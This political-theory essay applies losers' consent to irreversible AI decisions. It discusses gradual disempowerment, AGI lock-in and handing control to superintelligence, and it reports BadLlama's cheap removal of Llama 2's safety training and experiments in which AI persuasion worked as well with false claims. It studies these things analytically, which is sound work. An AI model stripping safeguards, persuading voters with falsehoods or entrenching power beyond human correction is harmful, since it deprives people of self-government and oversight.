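Losers have reasons to accept a result that don't depend on winning later, such as equal respect for everyone's judgment and the value of peace. The German jurist Zippelius (1987), in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, defended majority rule in response to the protests. He addressed the protesters' question of whether majorities should bind people even on matters of existence, such as a decision that might bring war closer or speed up environmental destruction.

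One of his answers, which resembles Locke's, is that agreeing to a political system means accepting decisions one opposes. Another is that when people can't compromise or avoid a decision, somebody has to decide, and like Kelsen he thinks majority rule comes closest to letting everyone govern themselves. This second argument is the best reply to Guggenberger and Offe. Even if opponents of the missiles thought the vote did not bind them, they still had to say who should have decided on deployment. If the minority had decided, the majority could have called the result equally dangerous.

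But some of Zippelius's own arguments depend on decisions being open to change. He doubts that a narrow majority is wiser than a minority, and points out that today's minority view may become tomorrow's majority view without becoming any more reasonable. He hopes people will find and correct mistakes through a long process of trial and error with revisable decisions. That process doesn't help with a mistake that nobody can correct. He also says that agreement with the system justifies binding people only if they can choose whether to belong to it, which few can.

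Zippelius accepts that outvoted people lose some freedom, and wants basic rights and proportionality to limit the loss. An article in the German political journal Politische Studien (2021) similarly says that accepting majority decisions requires mutual consideration, willingness to compromise, and rights that minorities can enforce in court. These would also help the losers of an irreversible vote, especially if the majority shaped the decision to limit the harm. A government that compensates people before flooding their valley, or moves a road to spare a village, gives the losers a reason to accept the result that does not depend on the next election.

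### Permanent guarantees

Permanence can also help people who expect to lose. A constitutional right to use a minority language takes a decision away from future majorities, and the minority wants that right to be permanent. In the model, people who have lost the first of a series of fair tosses prefer a permanent settlement to the series if the settlement gives them more than 48 percent of what it covers. A group that expects to lose nearly every vote would accept a much smaller share.

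Guarantees of free elections, free speech and the right to form parties also protect the losers' chance of winning later. Guggenberger and Offe's argument, like Kelsen's, supports these guarantees because they keep later majorities able to decide. The argument counts only against locks that take that ability away.

Permanent guarantees still bind people who never agreed to them. Andrae notes that constitutions can protect future generations from the living but can also restrict them. Some early guarantees protected slavery. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out any amendment to bring that date forward. This guarantee was meant to protect a minority of states, at the expense of enslaved people, who had no vote.

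### People who never had a vote

Przeworski's argument is about people who voted and lost. Irreversible decisions also affect people who were too young to vote, were not yet born, or lived somewhere else. They can't have consented as losers, because they never took part in the vote.

The political scientist Zürn (2013), in *„Critical Citizens“ oder „Critical Decisions“*, argues that this problem is growing. Governments now know more about the long-term effects of their decisions, but elections still reward short-term benefits. Majorities that benefit from the status quo can block change at the expense of minorities and future generations. Decisions also have more effects across borders. He asks whether a majority decision in the United States not to cut carbon emissions is still democratic if people on Pacific islands lose their homes forever as a result.

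Zürn thinks this may help explain why people trust courts and expert bodies more than parliaments while still supporting democracy, though he offers it as a hypothesis for further research. There are simpler explanations, for example that courts rarely raise taxes.

Andrae imagines a vote in which everyone now alive and all future generations could take part. Reversibility is a practical substitute for this impossible vote because it lets later generations reject what earlier ones chose. It works less well for outsiders such as the islanders, who will never have a vote in an American election, no matter how easily American laws can be reversed.

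No majority could satisfy everyone in Andrae's imaginary vote either, because some future people will be glad of a decision that others regret. But they would probably all want to keep as many options as they could, which is a reason for today's voters to be careful with decisions that remove options.

### Newfoundland joins Canada, 1948

Newfoundland, now part of Canada, governed itself until 1934, when it was close to bankruptcy and handed power to a commission appointed by Britain. After the Second World War, Britain asked the voters how they wanted to be governed. In the first referendum, on 3 June 1948, 44.6 percent chose a return to self-government, 41.1 percent chose joining Canada, and 14.3 percent chose keeping the commission. The second referendum, on 22 July, left the commission off the ballot, and voters chose Canada over self-government by 78,323 votes to 71,334, or 52.3 percent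 to 47.7.

Self-government would have been much easier to reverse than joining Canada. If it had won, a later majority could still have negotiated to join Canada, and many of its supporters argued for that order. Leaving Canada would require the agreement of the rest of the country, because the law that admitted Newfoundland became part of Canada's constitution. The vote therefore took away the power of Newfoundland's voters to reverse the decision alone, although nothing physical prevented Newfoundland from leaving.

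The losers had reason to be angry. Their option had come first in June, and Britain had put union with Canada on the ballot even though most members of the elected convention that debated the country's future had voted against including it. The minority was also concentrated in one territory, around St. John's, the capital. By Vobruba's conditions, the losers were unlikely to accept the result.

After the referendum, opponents of the union tried to stop it before it took effect, as the model suggests losers would. Some petitioned the British parliament, and a group of former legislators went to court and lost. Chesley Crosbie, a businessman who had campaigned for economic union with the United States and was on the delegation negotiating with Canada, refused to sign the terms. Newfoundland became a province on 31 March 1949, and some people in St. John's hung black cloth on their houses.

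Most of them then went into ordinary politics. Many of the campaigners joined the Progressive Conservative Party, which won only 5 of the 28 seats in the first provincial election that May. Peter Cashin, one of the fiercest opponents of joining Canada, won a seat as an independent. The Liberals, who had led the campaign for Canada, governed the province until the Conservatives replaced them in 1972. There was no armed resistance, and no separatist party has ever come close to power. Crosbie's son John became Canada's finance minister in 1979.

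The losers' chance of reversing the decision was too small to explain this. Their gains from the new arrangement probably mattered more. Canadian family allowances began almost at once and gave many poor households more cash than they had ever had. The losers could also compete for power in the province and in Ottawa. This fits Vobruba's idea that a minority may later accept an irreversible decision if it shares in the success.

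Some Newfoundlanders still believe that Britain and Canada rigged the vote, and resentment revived when things went badly. In 1992 the federal government closed the collapsed northern cod fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. Critics blamed the collapse on decades of federal mismanagement. An independent Newfoundland might not have managed the fishery any better, but its voters could at least have dismissed the government responsible.

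### Stuttgart 21, 2011

Stuttgart 21 is a project to replace Stuttgart's main railway station, where trains have to reverse out, with an underground one that they can run straight through. Andrae cites it as a large project that is in practice irreversible, because so much money and so many other plans depend on it. Building it meant demolishing the side wings of the protected 1920s station and felling old trees in the park next door.

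Parliaments at several levels had approved the project, but the protests grew when demolition began in 2010. On 30 September, police used water cannon and pepper spray to clear demonstrators from the park and injured more than a hundred. After the Baden-Württemberg state election the following March, the Greens, who opposed the station, led the state government for the first time. Their coalition partners, the Social Democrats, supported the station, so the two parties agreed to let the voters decide.

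The bitterly contested referendum on 27 November 2011 asked whether the state should withdraw its share of the funding. About 41 percent voted to withdraw and 59 percent voted against. The result was closer in the city of Stuttgart, where 47 percent voted to withdraw and 53 percent voted against.

By then, cancelling was already expensive. The railway company put the cost at about 1.5 billion euros, while opponents said it was closer to 350 million. Voters who disliked the project had a reason to vote for finishing it if they believed the company's estimate. This is a weakness of referendums on projects that have already begun, because earlier decisions have made one of the answers more expensive.

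Winfried Kretschmann, the Green head of the state government, had opposed the station for years, but he accepted the result and said his government would help build it. The police cleared the protest camp in the park in February 2012 without repeating the violence of 2010, and workers felled the trees. Other opponents kept protesting and held their 500th weekly demonstration in February 2020. They argued that voters had approved a project that would cost 4.5 billion euros, not the one the railway company was building. The company raised its estimate to 6.5 billion in 2013 and later to about 11 billion. Opponents collected signatures for a new vote in the city, but the council ruled their petitions unlawful, and a federal court agreed in 2016.

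Both the Greens and the demonstrators obeyed the result, but only the Greens clearly accepted it. The demonstrators' objection was partly about whether the decision could still be reversed. They wanted a second vote because the facts had changed, but by the time the new facts came out, most of the money was committed and part of the old station was gone. In 2013 the railway's board calculated that stopping would leave the company slightly worse off, so it decided to carry on.

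Probably few people would have fought a civil war over a station, whether or not they thought it was permanent. In the model's terms, the locked share was small, so the peaceful outcome is weak evidence of how people would behave if they lost something they could not live without. The case does show that a later victory may be worth little. A Green politician became mayor of Stuttgart in 2013, and the Greens finished first in the state elections of 2016 and 2021. Although the opponents' party then ran both the city and the state, the station went ahead.

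## Which decisions about AI are hard to undo

Newfoundland's voters knew what they were choosing and when it would take effect, and they could read the count in the newspaper. People affected by a decision about AI often have none of this information. Decisions about AI also differ in whether a later majority can change the law, reverse the effects or decide again.

### Publishing a model's weights

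In February 2023 Meta offered approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, its new language model. About a week later, somebody posted the files on an internet forum for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies, but by then too many people had the files for Meta to undo the release.

A government can still change the law after a model's weights are published, but the release itself becomes irreversible within days because the weights are so easy to copy. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) points out that once information is stored in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate effort can erase it. That passage is about how a future regime could protect its own AI systems, but the same is true of a leaked or published model. To delete every copy of LLaMA, a government would have to search computers all over the world, including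 in countries that refused to help.

A company that releases a model's weights gives up control over how the model behaves. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than 200 dollars.

People who favour publishing weights seldom claim that the copies can be recalled, but they argue that this doesn't matter for long. Newer models have far surpassed LLaMA, and defenders can study and use a published model as easily as attackers can. This has been a good argument so far, but it depends on what the model can do. A model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus could still do so ten years later, even if newer models were far more capable.

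Companies face a milder version of this choice with every model. Axios reported in November 2026 that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether some internal models could safely be released at all. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, the report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. But these companies usually keep the weights of their best models and let customers use them over the internet, through a service the company can switch off.

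In *AI #197*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Mowshowitz (2026) warns that some new capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies with private models did not have a large lead. On that view, a company gains time by keeping its model weights private, and it can still publish them later, whereas publication cannot be undone. But waiting also leaves the most capable systems with a few owners, who may use the time to make themselves harder to challenge.

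### Letting government and the economy depend on AI

Suppose a tax office buys an AI system to sort its letters, then one to draft the replies, then one to decide the simple cases. The next minister could cancel any of these purchases. But in a 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues argued that many small steps like these could add up to a loss of human influence that nobody chose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument as saying that incentives could pull the economy, culture and the state away from what people want, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

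The argument is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and officials. If AI systems do the work and bring in the revenue, firms and governments have less reason to care what people want, even if everyone can still vote.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. One way to lose control is to become unable to change the goals. A parliament could keep all its legal powers and still lose control in this sense if it passed a law that every department no longer knew how to carry out. Chin and colleagues argue that such a loss of control can happen with AI far below superintelligence.

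The faster people lose the skills to do a job without AI, the sooner dependence on it becomes hard to reverse. Suppose a benefits office employed 1,000 caseworkers before it automated its decisions, and one experienced caseworker can train two newcomers in two years. If 50 experienced caseworkers remain when a new government decides to return to human decisions, the office has 150 caseworkers after two years, 450 after four and more than 1,000 after six. If only 10 remain, it needs ten years. If everyone has retired, nobody is left to train newcomers. Even with 50, the government would face another election before it finished rebuilding the staff.

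The numbers are invented, but some organisations already rely on AI this heavily. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). If Anthropic stopped using AI, it would have to hire many programmers and would fall behind its rivals. A country that went back to human labour while its neighbours kept using AI would have a similar problem.

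Changing suppliers is easier. In February 2026 President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, barred Anthropic from government contracts after it refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. Competitors, notably OpenAI, quickly offered to take its place. This shows that a government can replace one company's AI with another's while there are several to choose from, but not that it could do without AI.

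Some people doubt that dependence on AI is advancing very fast, or that it is permanent. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, said in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026 that people who expected AI to take over would have predicted far more unemployment by now if someone had described today's systems to them five or ten years ago (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to spread through the economy because organisations change slowly.

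If they are right, voters will have more elections in which to react. But the speed at which people come to depend on something is a poor guide to whether they can stop. Ball also conceded that if companies run by AI began to beat their human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to go. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a similar case in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, though he treats it as an unlikely extreme.

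*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts delegating work to AI as permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic way of getting their influence back. People who can still make the decisions, replace the system and revise the arrangement have not been permanently disempowered. By this test, the benefits office could take back its decisions if it still had 50 experienced caseworkers, but would have little or no realistic way to do so with none, even though the law is the same in both cases.

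*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that societies may have stopped organising themselves around human flourishing long before AI. Even if they did, the institutions people complain about today still employ people who know how to run them.

### Giving AI systems legal or political rights

Idaho barred AI from legal personhood in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. Either state can repeal its law and grant AI rights later, but some rights may be hard to take back once granted.

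A law against deleting certain AI systems would be easy to repeal, and few of its effects would last. Letting AI systems own businesses would be harder to undo, because a later government that changed its mind would have to confiscate those businesses, which by then might employ thousands of people.

Giving AI systems the vote would be the hardest decision to undo, because it changes who decides next time. In 1959 Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and in 1971 they voted by about two to one in favour. Campaigners could try again after the first result, but nobody could realistically reverse the second, since a great many women would have had to vote to give up their own vote. Few people now regret that, and the decision deserved to be permanent.

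AI voters would differ from new human voters because people can copy and design them. If a country with 50 million human voters gave every AI system a vote, humans would become a minority once more than 50 million AI systems were running. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill writes that most of the beings people create will probably be AI, and that their makers will be able to choose their preferences. Kelsen's case for majority rule depended on voters changing their minds. If the makers had fixed the preferences of a large bloc of voters, the human minority could never win them over.

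Governments have taken the vote away from people. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, after it adopted a new constitution. So political rights can be reversed when those who hold them are weaker than those who want to remove them. Giving AIs the vote might be harder to undo, because AI voters might not be the weaker side.

Refusing rights to AI systems could also do permanent harm if some of them turn out to have experiences that matter. Deleting the only copy of such a system would be as final as a death. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases to the public for at least as long as the company exists. Storing the weights costs little and lets people decide the question of rights later.

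Politics currently favours refusal, or at least politicians see an advantage in it. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, argued that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

### Building superintelligence

Finnveden and colleagues made the most detailed case that AI could make a political arrangement permanent. They assume only artificial general intelligence (AGI), not superintelligence, and define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

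They begin with the reasons regimes have fallen in the past. Foreign armies invaded, as they did twelve years into Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich". Rulers died, and their successors thought differently. New technology changed people's values, and insiders rebelled. They then argue in three steps that AGI could remove each of these:

1. An institution could store its goals exactly. Writing preserves only a little of what an author thought, but a stored AI mind could say what the founders would have wanted in a case they never imagined.
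2. The institution could carry out those goals faithfully, because AI systems would do the work that people do now. It could restart an original copy for every important decision, and have many copies vote to cancel out random errors.
3. If it were already dominant, it could afford to watch any rival closely enough to stop it becoming a threat.

They conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They are least sure of the second step, since nobody yet knows how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. But they expect misaligned AI to rule in the end if people never learn how and keep building more capable systems, so ordinary politics would not return in that case either.

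They claim that this is feasible but leave open how likely it is. They accept that perhaps almost nobody would set up an institution whose goal they could not later change.

They define lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how something will turn out in the long run. This is broader than defining it as a state of affairs that later people cannot change. MacAskill prefers their definition because it covers rulers who could change society but never will. People outside the ruling group are as powerless against such rulers as they are against a law of nature. In the coin-toss model, the incumbent wins every toss whether change is impossible or the rulers never choose it.

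MacAskill adds that rulers could make their power permanent in stages. If they secured it for ten years, they could use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

An invented example shows how much a regime's chance of lasting depends on whether its risk of failure falls over time. Suppose a regime has a 90 percent chance of surviving each period. If every period lasts ten years, the regime's chance of surviving 1,270 years is about one in 650,000. If the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, 1,270 years is seven periods, and the chance is 48 percent. If the risk of failure also halves from each period to the next, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

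No regime has ever secured longer and longer periods of control for itself. MacAskill thinks the American founders may turn out to have come close, since some of their values have lasted about 250 years. He believes AGI could compress the development of many of the relevant inventions into years or decades, and that the point of no return could come before the technology for permanent control exists. He says he is not confident that any of this will happen.

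If it did, reversal might have no drawbacks. Sienicki and Sienicki list reasons why an off switch may not be enough, including that a system can run in many places, that people may depend on it, and that they may notice the danger too late. They are also sceptical, writing that many of the scenarios rely on abilities nobody has demonstrated, and that anyone who predicts a permanent catastrophe has to explain both why things would go wrong and why people would fail to recover. That seems right. Finnveden and colleagues do this better than most, because they explain step by step what would stop people from recovering.

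Choosing not to build superintelligence keeps the choice open only if nobody else builds it. The usual argument for racing is that a country that held back could find that a rival had built it first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reason for racing is also a reason not to. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it finished. The country building it would also be rushing to make something powerful enough to destroy that country if it lost control. They therefore think that each state would rather hold back if it could check that the others were doing so too. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that not building such systems is the only plan he knows of that does not end in handing over control to AI or in something at least as bad.

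### Passing laws that bind later majorities

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

Congress could have repealed the ban at any time, but lifting it would have been harder than imposing it. The ban was part of a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while a separate repeal would normally have needed 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Voters in the states would have lost more, because a majority in California could have elected any legislature it liked and still not had a working AI law. Two presidential elections would have passed before the ban expired.

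Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would hold companies back, and that a pause would give Congress time to write a single national law. This is reasonable if not much happens during the pause. But in the ten years before the law expired in 2035, companies could have published many sets of model weights and many offices could have lost their last caseworkers, and some of the effects of having no rules would have outlasted the law.

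In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The next president can revoke that order on their first day in office. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety requirements while still supporting state laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since published an essay on what AI legislation should contain. If Congress passed ordinary safety laws of this kind, a later Congress could change them.

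Laws have never bound a determined majority for long, because people have to enforce them. North Carolina, for example, replaced a constitution that was meant never to be violated. MacAskill describes a constitution that would not have this weakness. Its drafters would train an AGI to understand the text and make enforcing it the AGI's goal. They would give the AGI authority over whoever carries out the law, store copies of its weights in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors still interpret the text the same way. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant.

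Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way. Both might want to, since it could spare them a war, and they could set a date for the arrangement to end.

Once an AI was switched on to enforce such a law, a vote alone could not repeal it, because people would also have to defeat the AI. MacAskill's treaty depends on each side being able to examine the other's AI systems and predict what they will do, and he says only that future advances would make this possible in principle. Until then, people would have to trust a government that says an AI will uphold its constitution forever.

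### The dispute of November 2026

Some people who build AI think it should eventually make the large decisions. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a big AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity. He did not prefer this, but could see no other option once superintelligence exists. Teslo also discusses the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people were satisfied a godlike AI shared their values, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". She asks at what point most people would consent to this.

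On 25 November Mills, citing unnamed sources, reported in Axios that a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. She also quoted Amodei, who had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". His 2024 essay described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people. She noted that he had also said people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

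Anthropic's rivals had already defended human control without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro.

Ball calls the view they opposed the "silent consensus". *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) is his Harvard lecture, published as an essay on OpenAI's website and marked as his own opinion. In it, he said that people in the industry share this consensus because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

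Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that gains in efficiency or security could never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also said that people must supervise AI systems that build their own successors, because otherwise capabilities could grow faster than anyone can control. He accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control without changing their products (Mills 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

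Axios stood by its report. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that the original reading is reasonable given Amodei's own writing and blunter statements by other Anthropic leaders.

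The quotations do not establish what Amodei believes. He offered the 2024 passage as one possibility, and *All Watched Over* (2026), a critical essay on the blog Windows on Theory, acknowledges that he stressed his uncertainty. The essay objects that AI systems in such an economy would be like parents who decide how to reward their children. No one knows how common the view is, either. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of people in AI safety support a handover, but she had been in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote her essay.

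Kulveit and colleagues worry that if AI does enough tasks, people could lose their influence without anyone deciding that AI should govern. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is sensible, but for people who object to AI doing a job, whether they could take the job back matters more than whether it counts as governing.

### Who decides

Majorities take few of these decisions.

| Decision | Who usually takes it | How voters could object beforehand |
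|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | The company that trained the model | Only if a law requires permission |
| Depending on AI | Thousands of firms and offices, separately | In elections, though seldom about any one purchase |
| Rights for AI systems | Legislatures, courts or voters | In elections or a referendum |
| Building superintelligence | A few companies, or a government | Only if a government regulates or funds it openly |
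| Binding laws | Legislatures | In elections, before the law passes |

*The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent, despite what they say about respecting democracy. Handing the work to the state would not necessarily help. Katzke and Futerman argue that a government racing to build superintelligence would have to work fast and in secret, and therefore without public input. The president and his defence secretary also decided to bar Anthropic from government contracts without a vote in Congress.

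In an earlier essay quoted by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, where he sits on the board, Ball wrote that there is no "we" who decides where AI is going, and that "History does not unfold by show of hands." This is a fair description of how technology has usually spread, but a few companies are building the most capable AI systems, and each has a chief executive who could decide to stop. In September 2026 Huamani reported that several of these executives agreed on the need for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators continuous access to the companies, similar to what employees have, and Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to it.

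Research on losers' consent studies people who lose votes, so it explains little about decisions made without one. Lévesque could tell his supporters to accept the result because they knew from the vote that about 60 percent of voters had disagreed with them. People who object to a company's decision to train a more powerful model have no such result to accept. They may even be the majority, as Williams believes opponents of a handover are. Locke's and Waldron's arguments give them no reason to accept the decision, because both are about decisions that a majority has made.

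Without a vote count, the company also doesn't know how many people would resist, and those people don't know how many others agree with them. Przeworski thinks elections give both sides this information.

Elected governments are free to stop AI companies, so doing nothing is also a choice, and voters can punish a government for it. This is a weak defence for the companies because AI is one issue among dozens, and Pasquino warned against treating an election as a verdict on any single policy. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so its investors may get to vote on some of its affairs, according to the number of shares they own, but nobody else affected by its decisions has a vote.

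## How AI could change the losers' chance of winning and power to resist

Voters can punish a government for its decisions about AI only if an election can still remove it. In Przeworski's argument, this depends on the losers' chance of winning a later election and on their chance of winning a fight, which deters the winners from refusing to leave office. AI could change both, even in a country that never votes on AI.

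### How large an advantage the losers can bear

In the coin-toss example, losers comply until the incumbent's chance of re-election reaches about 94 percent. Experiments on persuasion measure changes in opinion, so it helps to convert that limit into votes. Suppose two parties are evenly matched, and scandals, recessions and other events shift the incumbent's share of the vote with a standard deviation of 3 points, so that it falls between 47 and 53 percent in about two elections in three. The table adds an advantage that every incumbent has in every election.

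| Lasting advantage, in points of the vote | Chance that the incumbent wins again | Value of complying | Value of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.80 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 4.74 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4.64 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 4.24 | 4 |
| 4.8 | 0.944 | 4.00 | 4 |

An incumbent would need an advantage of almost five points in every election before the losers would do better to fight than to accept defeat. A much smaller advantage can decide a single close election. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, but his opponents could still try again in 2004.

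### What a conversation with a chatbot can change

Early trials suggested that AI would let campaigns produce messages cheaply but would not make them much more persuasive. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, reviewed experiments in which AI-written messages raised support for policies such as a smoking ban by 2 to 4 points. The messages were about as persuasive as ones written by people, and tailoring them to the reader made no clear difference.

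*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on how well 19 AI models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average, moved people's opinions 41 to 52 percent further than a 200-word message written by the same model. Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a simple instruction to persuade. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than one point.

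People are harder to persuade about presidential candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to chatbots that argued for a leading candidate in the American, Canadian or Polish election. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is more than a television advertisement usually achieves. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and real politics may be different, according to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025).

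*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test, which compared AI with skilled persuaders. It analysed 18,978 conversations on British policy questions and charitable giving. On the policy questions, AI beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, and professional canvassers by 5.9. Debaters who returned after eight hours of coaching, with the chance to practise against the AI, still lost by 4.1. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The AI's advantage seems to come from how many factual claims it can fit into a conversation. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

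Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers went back to 2,782 of these people five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after one month. A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations just before people vote.

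Changing an opinion is also different from changing a vote, so a shift on an opinion scale doesn't directly show the effect on an election. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by much the same team, reports that a chat with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the chats that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

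### From experiments to elections

Campaigns have trouble getting voters to talk to a chatbot. In the 2026 race for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court, a group aligned with the Democrats hired a company called Convos to text more than a million voters, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. The texts led to just over 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks. If one in ten of those people had changed their vote because of the chat, that would have been about 1,000 votes in a race that the group's candidate, Chris Taylor, won by a large margin.

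Other companies get similar rates. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* quotes a partner at a firm that sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. The people in the experiments, by contrast, had agreed to take part and were paid.

Suppose only the incumbent's party used AI to talk with voters, and it reached 10 percent of them in the last week of the campaign, far more than anyone reached in Wisconsin. If 4 percent of those voters switched to the incumbent, the party would gain 0.4 points, and its chance of winning would rise from 50 to about 55 percent. The losers would hardly notice the difference, and they could hire the same kind of company for the next election.

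Losers could probably afford to use AI persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, extra training in persuasion raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as that of a much larger commercial model. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals.

They also describe a more worrying case, in which the company that supplies the AI favours one side. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general chatbots every week, so the supplier doesn't need anyone to answer a text. If half of all voters used the same chatbot, and it moved four in a hundred of them towards the government, the government would gain 2 points and have about a 75 percent chance of re-election. On the numbers above, the losers would still comply, but they could not cancel this advantage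 by hiring a chatbot of their own. Repeated conversations might also keep the effect from fading, but the experiments have not tested this.

Small average effects can hide larger ones on particular groups. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Racially-targeted voter suppression ads likely decreased 2016 election turnout* describes research on online advertisements that discouraged particular groups from voting. These advertisements did not use AI chatbots. Discouraging people from voting is probably easier than persuading them to switch sides, and the persuasion experiments don't measure it.

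### Forecasts and the belief in forecasts

Przeworski called democracy "organized uncertainty" in 1991, because the parties know the rules but not who will win. In 2023 the political scientist Andreas Jungherr thought AI was unlikely to remove this uncertainty by predicting how people will vote. Models can predict committed partisans reasonably well, at least where there are two main parties, but people who take little interest in politics don't always vote, and their reasons vary. Modellers also mostly can't find out how individuals voted because ballots are secret, which is still true even though AI has become far more capable since 2023.

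Even a perfect forecast of the next election would not make the losers fight. Suppose the losers in the worked example learn that they will certainly lose the next election but will have even chances after that. Complying is then worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 4.8, or 4.62, which is still more than the 4 they expect from fighting. They would comply even if they knew they would lose the next five elections, when complying is worth 4.06. They would do better to fight only if they knew they would lose the next six. A forecast would have to reach more than twenty years ahead to change their choice, and no one can say which parties will exist by then.

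Good forecasts would be more dangerous if a ruler could choose whether to hold a vote. In 1988 Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet, held a referendum on staying in office for another eight years. He expected to win, lost by 56 percent to 44, and left the presidency in 1990. His constitution had scheduled the vote, and he might have held it even if he had expected to lose. But some rulers have lost power because they misjudged their popularity, and a ruler with accurate predictions would make that mistake less often.

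Jungherr was more worried that people would *believe* AI had made elections predictable or easy to rig, because that belief would give losers a pretext for rejecting results. He points to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that claimed it could steer voters with data from Facebook. There is little sign that its methods had much effect on the Brexit referendum or the 2016 American election, but many people still think they did.

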